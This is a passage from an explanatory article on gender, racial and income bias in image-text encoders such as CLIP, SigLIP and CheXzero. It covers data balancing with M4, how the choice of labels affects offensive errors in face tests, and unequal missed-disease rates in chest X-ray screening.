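The definitions for a model f replace the marks with the probabilities that f assigns to an input x:

representation bias = max_k |π_k − E[f_k(x)]|

association bias = max_{k,r} |E[f_r(x) | s_k = 1] − E[f_r(x) | s_k = 0]|

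In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 pictures, each of one man or one woman. Six of the 600 men and 20 of the 400 women are nurses. If the target is half men and half women, the representation bias is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Nurses make up 5% of the women and 1% of the men, so the association bias for nursing is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

### How M4 chooses what to keep

The balancing algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each example a weight q between 0 and 1. The researchers then keep the example with probability q. The weights have to meet two sets of conditions, within small tolerances:

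E[q (s_k − π_k)] = 0 for every group k

E[q (s_k − π_k) y_r] = 0 for every group k and concept r

The first set of constraints fixes the groups' proportions. When those constraints hold, the second set makes the covariance between each group and each concept zero. Because the marks can only be 0 or 1, zero covariance means the group and the concept are independent.

In the invented example, each female nurse adds 0.5 to the sum for women and nursing, each male nurse subtracts 0.5, and everyone else adds nothing. The unweighted sum is 10 − 3 = 7. Giving the female nurses a weight of 0.3 brings it to zero. Giving the men who are not nurses a weight of about 0.64 then makes the numbers of men and women equal. On average, 386 of each remain, including 6 nurses. That is 77% of the pictures, the largest share that can meet both conditions exactly.

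With many groups and concepts, the conditions can conflict. M4 therefore treats them as penalties and minimises:

½ E[u (q − η)²] + V × (sum of all violations beyond the tolerances)

Here η is the share of the data to keep, V sets how heavily violations count, and u is an optional importance score for each example. The algorithm goes through the data one example at a time and maintains a price for every condition:

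1. It works out how far the example pushes each condition up or down. A female nurse pushes "women and nursing" up.
2. It multiplies each push by the current price and adds up the results. A high total lowers the example's weight below η, and a negative total raises it, within the limits of 0 and 1.
3. It raises the price of any condition that the weighted examples still violate.

Once the multipliers on the balance conditions settle, they determine the weight of any new example, so the method can handle billions of pairs. Google's researchers could keep at most 90% of their data while still meeting the conditions, so they dropped about 10% of the examples. Models trained on the balanced data saw some examples twice to match the total seen by models trained on the original data.

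The marks came from an image classifier and a keyword search of the captions. The researchers kept the two sets separate and removed the correlation between every combination of marks. Merging the sets can hide a bias. In an eight-example illustration, gender and occupation correlate positively in the image marks and negatively in the caption marks, but are uncorrelated after merging.

### Why "computer" and "briefcase" are on the list

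Even if "pilot" appears equally often with men and women in the data, a model may still associate pilots with men, because cockpits look like machines and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore made a second balanced version of the data, which also removed the correlation between gender and 42 proxies. A language model had suggested these proxies, including "computer", "briefcase", "scrubs" and "vacuum", as possible links between gender and an occupation.

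A smaller experiment shows that balancing data can work poorly when it overlooks a correlation. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained image networks to tell low digits from high ones. The colour of the noise at the top of each image usually matched the answer. Balancing digits against colours raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. In another version, where the position of a green cross also correlated with the answer, balancing only the colours left worst-group accuracy at 55.5%.

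But an incomplete list of proxies may not help. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that balancing some links but not others can even strengthen the dependence on gender.

### What the balanced data changed

To measure representation bias, the researchers gave each model about 8,000 ImageNet pictures and the labels "man" and "woman", then averaged the difference between the two probabilities. To measure association bias, they used three sets of pictures of people, two of faces and one of everyday scenes. They computed the difference in each occupation's score between men and women, then averaged the absolute differences across occupations.

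Balancing reduced both biases. The original and balanced runs otherwise followed the same recipe, so this is direct evidence that associations in the data cause at least part of the bias. Training longer on the original data did not reduce representation bias, and it increased association bias, probably because the model had more time to learn those associations.

Adding proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with larger embeddings and longer training, but it made association bias worse than balancing gender and occupation alone did. This is likely because, when M4 cannot satisfy all its conditions, each added proxy can loosen the ones that concern occupations.

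The researchers also switched datasets during training, from balanced to original or the reverse, after 0% (so the whole run used the second dataset), 10% or 90% of the run. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even when that was only the final 10% of the run, or 100 million pairs. Ending training on balanced data can therefore correct this bias, but later training on ordinary web data can undo the correction.

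Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whichever dataset came first. Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training reduced the bias slightly. No run used balanced data for between 10% and 90% of training, so the bias may not fall in strict proportion to the amount of balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend balancing from the start.

The paper does not test why the two biases behave so differently, but the geometry of the embeddings suggests a reason. A general preference for "man" can come from one label vector lying slightly too close to images of every kind, and a small shift of that vector corrects the bias for all of them. Associations with occupations may be harder to correct because they involve many vectors and a short final stage of training contains few examples of most occupations.

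### Accuracy, and why the model should still recognise gender

A model that could not detect gender would have no gender bias, but it also could not reliably choose between a caption containing "mother" and one containing "father" for a picture. M4 avoids this problem because it leaves the gender words and the pictures unchanged and adjusts only how often they occur with other concepts. When the researchers used the models to label people as "man" or "woman", they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the original and balanced versions.

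Balancing improved image classification on average but worsened retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption). The cause was a side effect of balancing, which disproportionately discarded pictures of people. An object detector found about 25% fewer adults after balancing. ImageNet, a standard classification test, has few labels for people, but about 40% of the images in COCO, a standard retrieval test, have captions that mention them. Randomly dropping examples with people produced the same pattern. In a preliminary test, replacing words such as "gentlemen" with neutral ones such as "people", instead of dropping examples, largely avoided the side effect.

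A further experiment combined balancing, including proxies, with better data and a newer training method. The researchers discarded pairs whose image and caption matched poorly, then trained SigLIP, a variant of CLIP that classifies each image-caption pair separately as a match or a mismatch, on 10 billion examples. To measure association bias, they gave the model random images of a man and a woman and had it select the one with a given occupation. The bias figures below are the difference between how often it selected the man and how often it selected the woman, for the occupation with the largest difference.

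| SigLIP result (%) | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Association bias, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Association bias, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Association bias, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet zero-shot accuracy | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, right caption in top 5 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, right image in top 5 | 73.4 | 73.7 |

The loss in retrieval disappeared. The gains in accuracy are small, and the researchers give no error margins, so it is safer to conclude only that balancing did no harm here. The filter, the training method and the amount of training all changed together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

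Most of the association bias also remained. A difference of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and balancing lowered this to about 65%. Under the ratio formula for an ideal model, perfectly balanced data should leave no average gap. Mistaken marks, unlisted links and conflicts between conditions may all contribute to the remaining gap. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018), an earlier study of image recognition, found that models' outputs could still reveal people's gender after the researchers had balanced gender against the labelled objects. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues similarly concluded that balancing helps but does not ensure fair behaviour in later uses.

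### Later tests at larger scale

Google has since used M4's filtering in a family of openly available encoders, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) describe in *SigLIP 2*. They compared the tendency to associate random objects with one gender in the new models and in the original SigLIP:

| Image encoder | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 (86 million parameters) | 35.6% | 19.4% |
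| L/16 (303 million) | 35.5% | 7.3% |
| So400m/14 (400 million) | 33.3% | 7.4% |

A score of 35.5% means that the model matched random images with men instead of women about 85.5% of the time. At 7.3%, the split is about 57 to 43.

SigLIP 2 also has additional training objectives and more multilingual data, so this is not a controlled test of M4. Multilingual data alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because an earlier multilingual SigLIP scored 37.3%. The amount of data is also an unlikely explanation. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested SigLIP models trained on unbalanced collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs. With the largest collection, the models still chose "male" over "female" for 85% to 87% of random images, and association bias did not fall either.

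Tschannen and colleagues attribute the weaker result for B/16 to larger models generally tending to be less biased, but the original SigLIP models hardly show this trend. The smallest SigLIP 2 models also had an extra final stage of training on 4 billion examples, selected for how much the model could still learn from them. If that selection restored some of the imbalance, it would have had a large effect, because representation bias reflects the data a model saw last. Tschannen and colleagues did not test this, and they give no figures for association bias, which is harder to correct than representation bias.

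Two studies fine-tuned encoders after pretraining. One, *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples with the gender changed, and reduced the gender gap on a benchmark by 6%. A version that used about a third of the data reduced it by 3%. Both versions also made the models about 3% better at identifying gender, which supports the view that a model can become less biased without losing its ability to recognize gender.

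*When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) reports a much larger effect from changing the training objective as well as the data. It tests encoders that a text prompt can direct to part of an image. Given four women and the prompt "the man", one encoder picked the Black woman 75.6% of the time (chance would be 25%). Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this only to 66.3%, while adding an objective that penalised such dependence on race lowered it to 29.4%. The correction also carried over to prompts absent from the fine-tuning. For "the girl" and four men, the rate for the Asian man fell from 54.9% to about 14%, well below chance, so the method can overcorrect. These results are consistent with Google's finding that a short stage on balanced data barely changes association bias, because Google changed only the data. They suggest that an objective aimed directly at an association can act faster.

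### Should developers correct bias at the source?

The main argument for balancing before or during pretraining is that one correction to an encoder affects every set of labels that users later write, whereas a correction to one user's thresholds affects only that user's classifier.

The benefit is less certain for other systems that developers build on top of the encoder. *From Global to Local* (2025) studied CLIP models that developers had connected to frozen language models and trained further. The resulting embedding spaces became similar regardless of the starting CLIP model, which weakened the effect of the original model's bias on later tasks. The same training may also weaken the effect of a correction. A zero-shot classifier uses the encoder without this further training, so the encoder's biases and corrections both affect it directly.

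M4's users also have to decide in advance which groups, target shares and concepts to list for correction, and SigLIP 2's results suggest that the benefit is mostly limited to what is on the list. The L/16 model's representation bias fell by four-fifths, but the gap between income groups in its accuracy on household objects fell only from 32.0 to 31.1 percentage points. Sarridis and colleagues found that a large SigLIP 2 model's worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was about 13 points lower than an older SigLIP model's. The models differ in size and other respects, so M4 may not have caused any of the difference, but balancing for gender clearly did not guarantee robustness to backgrounds.

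General improvements in data quality don't remove the need to choose either. Sarridis and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of about 2 billion pairs. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 78.7% for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, and 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered one. Larger models did not do reliably better. But DFNDR-2B extends the DFN method, and the DFN family scored highest on Ghate and colleagues' measure, which mixes social and harmless associations. Curation that makes a model less dependent on backgrounds may therefore leave its social associations intact or strengthen them.

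Other filters can harm groups that their designers did not consider. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) found that removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M increased gender disparities and had mixed effects by skin tone and age. It proposes choosing which duplicates to remove so that named groups stay represented. Wang and colleagues found that common quality filters can reduce cultural diversity and fairness while improving results on standard benchmarks. *No Filter* reports that restricting data to English disadvantages poorer communities. Google's original M4 experiments used only English data, and the SigLIP run that avoided the loss in retrieval relied on a quality filter. SigLIP 2's developers drew 10% of the pairs from non-English pages.

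Balancing may also interfere with later corrections. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend combining it with other methods, but Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing does not simply remove the unwanted link from the process that generated the data. It can create new dependencies, and a training penalty that would have worked on the original data may then fail. Developers therefore have to test the methods together as well as separately.

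Most users cannot afford to correct bias during pretraining. Each of Google's one-billion-pair models took about 1.3 days to train on 64 of the company's specialised chips. Google trained SigLIP 2 on 40 billion examples with up to 2,048 newer chips. Even users with that much computing power would need suitable training data, and Google's WebLI dataset is private.

People who cannot retrain a model can still replace its encoder. SigLIP 2 has the same architecture as SigLIP, so they can load the new weights and text tokeniser, recompute the embeddings and keep the rest of the system. This gives them a correction made during pretraining, but only for the attributes that Google chose.

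## OpenAI's face test: how the list of labels produces biased errors

People who keep an encoder as it is can still choose the labels, and this choice can greatly affect the results. In a test that OpenAI published with CLIP in 2021, adding the word "child" to a list of 21 labels cut the share of children aged 3 to 9 who received an offensive label from 35.0% to 4.3%, using the same encoder and photographs.

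### The test and its results

OpenAI's researchers had CLIP classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr that was designed to balance age, gender and seven racial categories. Fourteen of the labels named a race and a gender, such as "Black woman". Four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"), and three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). Google's photo app had already labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas in 2015, as Birhane and colleagues recall.

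*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports the rates in the first two columns below. Each image gets only one label, so the sum of the two rates is the share of people who received an offensive label of either kind.

| FairFace category | Crime-related (%) | Non-human (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 | 30.4 |
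| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 | 21.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave non-human labels to images of Black people almost twice as often as to images of any other group. It gave crime-related labels most often to images of White and Indian people. The combined rates for Black, White and Indian people were nearly equal, but non-human labels made up a larger share of the total for Black people.

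Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%). People under 20 had the highest rates of both crime-related labels (about 18%) and non-human labels (about 14%), so the researchers added "child" to the list. The combined rate then fell from 29.5% to 14.7% among people aged 10 to 19, but by no more than 1.3 percentage points in any age band from 20 upwards.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) calls such decisions "class design" and says they are especially important for CLIP because "any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result".

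### Why a missing label causes errors

The classifier has to choose from the list. The original list had no correct label for an eight-year-old girl, who is not a woman of any race, so her photograph went to whichever wrong label was nearest. In general, an image x gets an offensive label when:

highest x·t_c among offensive labels > highest x·t_c among the other labels

An error can therefore arise because an offensive label is too close or because every acceptable label is too far away. In the following invented example, only the second cause differs between two boys from different groups:

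| Cosine similarity | "man" | "criminal" | "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boy from group A | 0.215 | 0.220 | 0.250 |
| Boy from group B | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0.250 |

If the user offers only "man" and "criminal" as labels, the classifier labels the boy from group A "criminal" and the boy from group B "man". An auditor would find a large gap between the groups, although both boys are equally close to "criminal" and "man" fits the boy from group B only slightly better. When the user adds "child", the classifier labels both boys correctly and the gap disappears.

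Adding "child" doesn't change the odds between the other labels. At CLIP's usual multiplier of 100, the boy from group A starts with a 62% probability for "criminal" and 38% for "man". With "child" on the list, these fall to 4.6% and 2.8%, but the odds are still about 1.65 to 1.

Adding a label can therefore never increase the number of images assigned to any existing label, and removing one can never reduce the number assigned to those that remain. OpenAI's results fit this rule, since no age group's rate rose. But the gap between groups can still grow. If "child" lies closer to images of children in group B than to those in group A, adding it may correct most of the errors for B and few for A.

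A poorly fitting label may also explain why White people received so many crime-related labels. In a separate test of race classification, zero-shot CLIP was right for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all other faces. A linear classifier fitted to CLIP's embeddings was right for 93.4% and 92.8%. The embeddings evidently contained the information needed to classify White faces, but the label vectors captured it poorly, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is White. If images of White men match the label "White man" only weakly, "criminal" can be chosen with a lower score. OpenAI's researchers did not test this explanation.

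The list of labels also affects accuracy in tasks that don't involve race or gender. The researchers had CLIP match 515 surveillance-camera images to descriptions of the scene, with at least six options for each image, and it was right 91.8% of the time. When they added at least one nearly correct description, such as a parking lot with a car of the wrong colour, accuracy fell to 51.1%.

Even when the top label is correct, lower-ranked labels may reflect biased associations. OpenAI's researchers classified photographs of members of the US Congress using a list of 300 occupations. The most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Among labels with a probability as low as 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A user whose list lacked "lawmaker" and similar words would be more likely to see these biased labels.

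### How later models do on similar tests

*DataComp* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, repeated OpenAI's test with two newer models. Its researchers kept the race-gender labels but tested the crime-related and non-human labels separately. Non-human labels almost disappeared, with a highest rate of 0.1% for any racial group in FairFace. The separate lists cannot explain this, because removing the crime-related labels could only have raised the non-human rates. Crime-related labels remained common:

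| FairFace category | OpenAI's CLIP (%) | DataComp, filtered data (%) | DataComp, with extra data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 24.3 | 16.8 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 23.7 | 20.9 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 8.6 | 30.9 |

The groups with the lowest rates under OpenAI's model had the highest rates under the model in the last column, which was trained on four additional image collections. So these models don't all learn the same ranking of groups from the web. The model in the middle column was trained on images in which software had blurred most faces, yet it still gave crime-related labels to almost a quarter of White people.

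Birhane and colleagues also found that rates of non-human labels were close to zero on their standardised portraits. Their list had only one acceptable label, "human being", which may partly explain the very high rates of "criminal" described earlier. The portraits may also have contributed, since they show people with neutral expressions in identical grey T-shirts and look somewhat like police photographs.

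A model that almost never ranks a non-human label first may still associate faces with non-human labels. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked at the five highest-ranked labels for faces from videos of paid or volunteer participants.

The possible labels were the 1,000 ImageNet categories plus "people" and "face", and a result counted as harmful if at least three of the five labels returned were primates, "pig" or "cockroach". The average rate of harmful results was 72.9% for the darkest skin tones and 21.6% for lighter ones. For BLIP-2, a later model that does better than CLIP on standard benchmarks, the rates were both lower, at 44.5% and 6.7%, but the ratio between them was larger.

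The list inflates these absolute rates. Because it has only two labels for people, a face can have "people" and "face" as its two best matches and still count as harmful if the next three are labels for monkeys. The difference between skin tones is harder to dismiss, because every face was tested against the same list. The gender gap was less consistent across models. One CLIP model gave harmful results for 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them more often for men.

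The more recent *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* reverses the face test by giving an encoder one word and several people in a picture to choose from. The encoder chose the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often for crime-related words than for occupation words, and 12.8 points more often for "the monkey" than for "the dog". On real photographs, the gap between crime-related and occupation words was 2.6 points. The association with crime is not inevitable, since four other models that locate what a text names in a picture showed no such effect, with gaps between −1.0 and 0.6 points.

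For language models that accept images, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* reports gaps of 0.6 to 6.6 percentage points between FairFace groups, with no steady improvement as models get larger. These gaps don't measure offensive labels, so they can't be compared with the rates above.

### When one label vector is too narrow

Errors can also occur when the right label is on the list. A class's single vector may fit typical examples but not others, such as the peeled and puréed pears described earlier. Moayeri and colleagues also found that CLIP recognised typical foxes 84.5% of the time but Arctic foxes only 52.0%. An Arctic fox can look more like a typical wolf than a typical fox, so "wolf" may be the nearest label.

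This becomes a fairness problem when typical objects differ between places. If most captioned pictures of stoves come from wealthy households, the vector for "stove" will fit those stoves best. Adding more pictures of the same kind of stove wouldn't help the classifier recognize other kinds.

The remedy of Moayeri and colleagues uses a language model to list ways in which each class can vary. Some are specific to the class, such as its kinds, its possible states and the objects or backgrounds that often accompany it. Others apply to any class, such as the region or country where someone took the picture, or the income level there. A class can end up with hundreds of descriptions, but the method scores it by only the 16 closest to the image. A picture of a puréed pear is far from most descriptions of pears, so including them all would lower its score for "pear".

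Moayeri and colleagues tested the method on Dollar Street, which has pictures of household items from homes at different income levels, and GeoDE, which has everyday objects from six world regions. They also tested a method that adds random words or characters to the label and averages the resulting vectors:

| Accuracy (%) | Standard labels | Random additions | Multiple descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
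| Dollar Street, overall | 51.5 | 51.4 | 52.7 |
| Dollar Street, worst region | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dollar Street, worst income group | 34.8 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| GeoDE, overall | 90.2 | 91.6 | 91.8 |
| GeoDE, worst region | 86.6 | 89.1 | 89.1 |

On Dollar Street, the income group with the lowest accuracy gained about 2.5 points, twice the overall gain, but it was still 15.5 points below the average, compared with 16.8 before. On GeoDE, random additions did almost as well as the descriptions, so most of the gain there probably didn't come from what the descriptions meant.

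Users can also choose how many of the closest descriptions to count. Counting fewer helps unusual examples, but makes it more likely that one misleading description will cause images from another class to be mislabelled. In the tests, accuracy on the worst classes kept rising as the number fell, but overall accuracy eventually dropped. The method also depends on whether the encoder recognises the version described, and users can't know that in advance.

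### Criticisms of the test, and more systematic audits

Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023), in *Multimodal Bias*, argue that OpenAI's test was ad hoc, which makes it hard to extend to other biases. They also criticise FairFace's racial categories, which follow those of the US Census Bureau and may build an American view into the results. "Indian", for example, usually describes a nationality, and the category hides much of the variety among the people it covers. *IndicFairFace* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a balanced collection of Indian faces for auditing geographical bias.

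OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged much of this. They called the test preliminary and the categories reductive, and said they used those categories to allow comparison with earlier work. Another problem is that the 14.4% figure for Black people depends on the 21 labels used in the test as well as on CLIP.

One response is to test many more words. Mandal and colleagues collected 1,260 pictures by searching for "man" and "woman" in the main languages of nine world regions. They had CLIP label the pictures from lists of 100 occupations and 308 personality adjectives, then measured how closely the chosen words were associated with gender. For the pictures from West Asia and North Africa, CLIP most often chose the adjective "knowledgeable" for men and "modest" for women. Hamidieh and colleagues built a list of 374 terms for such audits.

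Longer lists make an audit less dependent on a few striking words, but they can still lack a correct answer. None of the adjectives in a list of 308 can be read reliably from a face, so the classifier still has to pick one that is false or unfounded. The results reveal associations, but they don't measure how often a sensible application would make a mistake.

*Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (Hall, Gustafson and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by testing labels that can be right or wrong. The study used about 25,000 pictures in which human annotators had marked 408 concepts, each a kind of object or person. For each concept, it compared average precision in pictures of men and pictures of women. Average precision measures how well a concept's score ranks pictures that contain it above pictures that don't, so the rest of the label list has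 much less influence.

For example, CLIP recognised neckties better in pictures of men. Twenty concepts also showed a sizeable gap in the same direction in a second dataset. Averaged over all concepts, the gaps largely cancelled out, so a single summary score would have hidden them. But the method can't cover labels such as "criminal", because the pictures don't show whether the label is correct.

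Wording remains a problem even with a fixed set of questions. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) used questions about crime and character in ten languages and found that the measured bias changed with the language, although the paper's text and tables give different figures for how much. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer in sentences, includes twelve fixed questions about threat and suspicion. Fixed questions make models comparable, but several of these ask why someone might mistake the person for a threat, so even a careful answer has to give reasons.

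### What rewording can and cannot repair

Rewording works best when the list lacks a correct label. It takes little effort and no access to the encoder, but someone has to notice that the label is missing. OpenAI's researchers noticed only because they broke down the errors by age. A user without such data could check the list beforehand by asking who or what might appear in the pictures and whether each would have an accurate label.

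Multiple descriptions help when the correct label is present but too narrow. They can help only with the kinds of variation that a person or language model lists, and most of the income gap on Dollar Street remained despite the gains.

Deleting an offensive label guarantees that the classifier will never output it. This is an obvious precaution for an application that doesn't need to identify criminals or apes. But the images that would have received the deleted label are given the next nearest one, which may also be wrong, and the embeddings still contain the association between those images and the deleted label.

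That association can still affect other uses of the same encoder. A search engine that ranks photographs by similarity to "criminal" doesn't compare "criminal" with other labels, so adding "child" to a classifier's list would not change where the boy from group A ranks in the results.

Adding categories does not make it legitimate to identify criminals from their faces. The classifier should give no answer, but the standard rule always picks the label with the highest score. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* tested an equivalent problem in an encoder that always had to point somewhere. The encoder's output was barely useful for telling requests it should answer, such as "the police officer", from those it should refuse, such as "the criminal". Low confidence did not reliably identify the requests to refuse, because a model can give a stereotyped answer with high confidence.

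The researchers then trained the encoder's text-steering layers to produce a separate "abstain" output, leaving the main image network frozen. At a standard threshold, the encoder abstained on 99.8% of the sensitive words used in training but only 62% of new ones. A user who can only edit label text can't train the encoder this way, and would have to block requests containing sensitive words before they reach the classifier.

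Rewording a label also gives little control over the size or direction of the change, because the text encoder determines where the new vector lies. If the classifier assigns a label too often, a score offset is a more direct fix. If the label vectors depend on gender or background, removing that attribute from the vectors comes closer to addressing the cause.

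## Chest X-rays: changing scores and thresholds while the embeddings stay fixed

A hospital that screens chest X-rays with a zero-shot classifier can't easily correct bias by rewording the labels, because they are fixed medical terms. It can still adjust the scores and thresholds used to turn similarities into decisions. CheXzero, one such classifier, ranks patients about as well as radiologists do, but it misses disease much more often in some groups than in others.

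CheXzero's developers further trained OpenAI's CLIP, without disease labels, on X-rays from a Boston hospital paired with the radiologists' written reports. To look for pneumonia, the program compares an X-ray with two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". The score increases with the X-ray's similarity to the first sentence minus its similarity to the second, and the program reports pneumonia if the score reaches a threshold.

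### Expert-level ranking, unequal misses

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero on five public collections:

| Collection | Origin | X-rays | Patients | Attributes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston | 357,167 | 61,927 | Sex, age, race |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | 64,925 | Sex, age, race |
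| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 30,805 | Sex, age |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 67,590 | Sex, age |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | 5,323 | Sex, age |

They chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J on a separate validation set. Youden's J is the share of sick patients the classifier flags, plus the share of healthy patients it does not flag, minus 1. They applied the same threshold to every patient, whatever their sex, age or race. Choosing the threshold requires X-rays with known diagnoses, so CheXzero's decisions are not purely zero-shot even though its scores are.

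The researchers compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 CheXpert X-rays. They measured how well it ranked patients by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. CheXzero's AUC was 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central part of the chest), 0.938 for fluid around the lungs and 0.919 for lung opacity. Its performance was comparable to or better than the radiologists'.

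But the gaps in miss rates between groups were larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists on all three findings. The researchers compared women with men, young adults with people over 80, Black with white patients, and Black women with white men.

They also examined the label "no finding" on MIMIC, where a false positive is a sick patient whom the classifier declares healthy. These errors were more common for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients, and more common still for Black women. Among women, the false-positive rates for the 18–40 and over-80 groups differed by about 20 percentage points. In groups where sick patients were declared healthy more often, healthy patients tended to be declared sick less often.

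For PadChest, the researchers selected 48 findings that had more than 100 images each and an AUC of at least 0.7. The miss rates of women and men differed by more than 5 points for 31 of these findings. The miss rates of patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 differed by more than 20 points for 45 of the findings.

### How much small groups could explain

Some of these gaps would appear by chance even if the classifier treated everyone alike. Suppose a finding has 100 images from women and 100 from men, and the true miss rate is 50% for both. The measured gap then has a standard error of about 7 points, so it will exceed 5 points about half the time. Chance has much less effect on findings with thousands of images, but a count of 31 out of 48 is weaker evidence than it looks.

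The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple lung nodules, which had 102 images. Yang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 22.5 to 26.0 points, which is too narrow for so few images. Even if the classifier had missed none of 51 images from one sex and 24% of 51 images from the other, the interval would span more than 20 points.

For tracheostomy tubes, the gap between the two age groups was 100 points, based on 163 images. If the patients' ages matched those in PadChest as a whole, only about 14 of these images came from patients aged 18 to 40. But chance can't explain the age gaps in general, because 45 of 48 findings had a gap above 20 points.

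Repeated images of the same patient add to the uncertainty. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled patients' recorded race so that the groups differed only by chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant gap in false alarms 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Resampling whole patients reduced the rate to 5.2%. MIMIC has almost six images per patient, and Yang and colleagues appear to have resampled individual images rather than whole patients, so their intervals for MIMIC are probably too narrow.

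In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero and five similar models on 8,950 MIMIC images from outside the training set. They found clear gaps by age but smaller ones by sex and race. Asian patients were an exception, with results often much better or much worse than average, possibly because few of them had each disease. The study measured how well the models ranked patients within each group, so it doesn't contradict the larger gaps in missed cases, which also depend on the threshold.

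### What the embeddings contain, and what might cause the gaps

Yang and colleagues tested whether CheXzero's embeddings carry demographic information by freezing the model and fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict patients' sex, age and race from the embeddings. On 480 MIMIC images balanced by these attributes, the probe's AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists predicted sex fairly well, age less well and race little better than chance.

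The evidence is less clear on how easily a linear probe can recover this information. Sourget and colleagues fitted their own probes to CheXzero and got average AUCs of 0.75 for sex, 0.76 for age and 0.66 for race. A small neural network reached 0.93 for sex, so the embeddings did encode sex, but not entirely along a single direction.

Neither result shows that the classifier uses information about sex or race to detect disease. The label vectors could be nearly perpendicular to the directions that reveal sex or race, and those directions would then hardly affect the score. Erasing the information a probe finds might therefore not equalise the rates of missed disease across groups.

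Yang and colleagues considered other causes too. Diseases were more common in some groups of MIMIC patients than in others, and the groups' embeddings had different distributions. They also mention medical devices visible in the images. Sourget and colleagues tested the effect of one such device, the chest drain, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. Five of the six models were worse at detecting collapsed lungs when no drain was present, and the patients without drains include those not yet treated, who would benefit most from a diagnosis.

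Zero-shot classification itself does not seem to be the main cause of the gaps between groups. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on disease labels, which had almost the same AUC for "no finding" on MIMIC (0.84 against 0.85). CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections.

As one correction, the researchers added the patient's group to the prompts, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". Each group then has its own pair of label vectors, so both the direction and the typical size of its scores can change. The gaps shrank for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. As with other wording changes, the effects are hard to predict.

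### Why one threshold gives unequal misses

A classifier can rank patients equally well in two groups and still miss far more disease in one of them. In this invented example, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and both groups face a threshold of 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, sick patients | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average score, healthy patients | 0.4 | 0.3 |
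| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sick patients missed | 16% | 50% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 16% | 2% |

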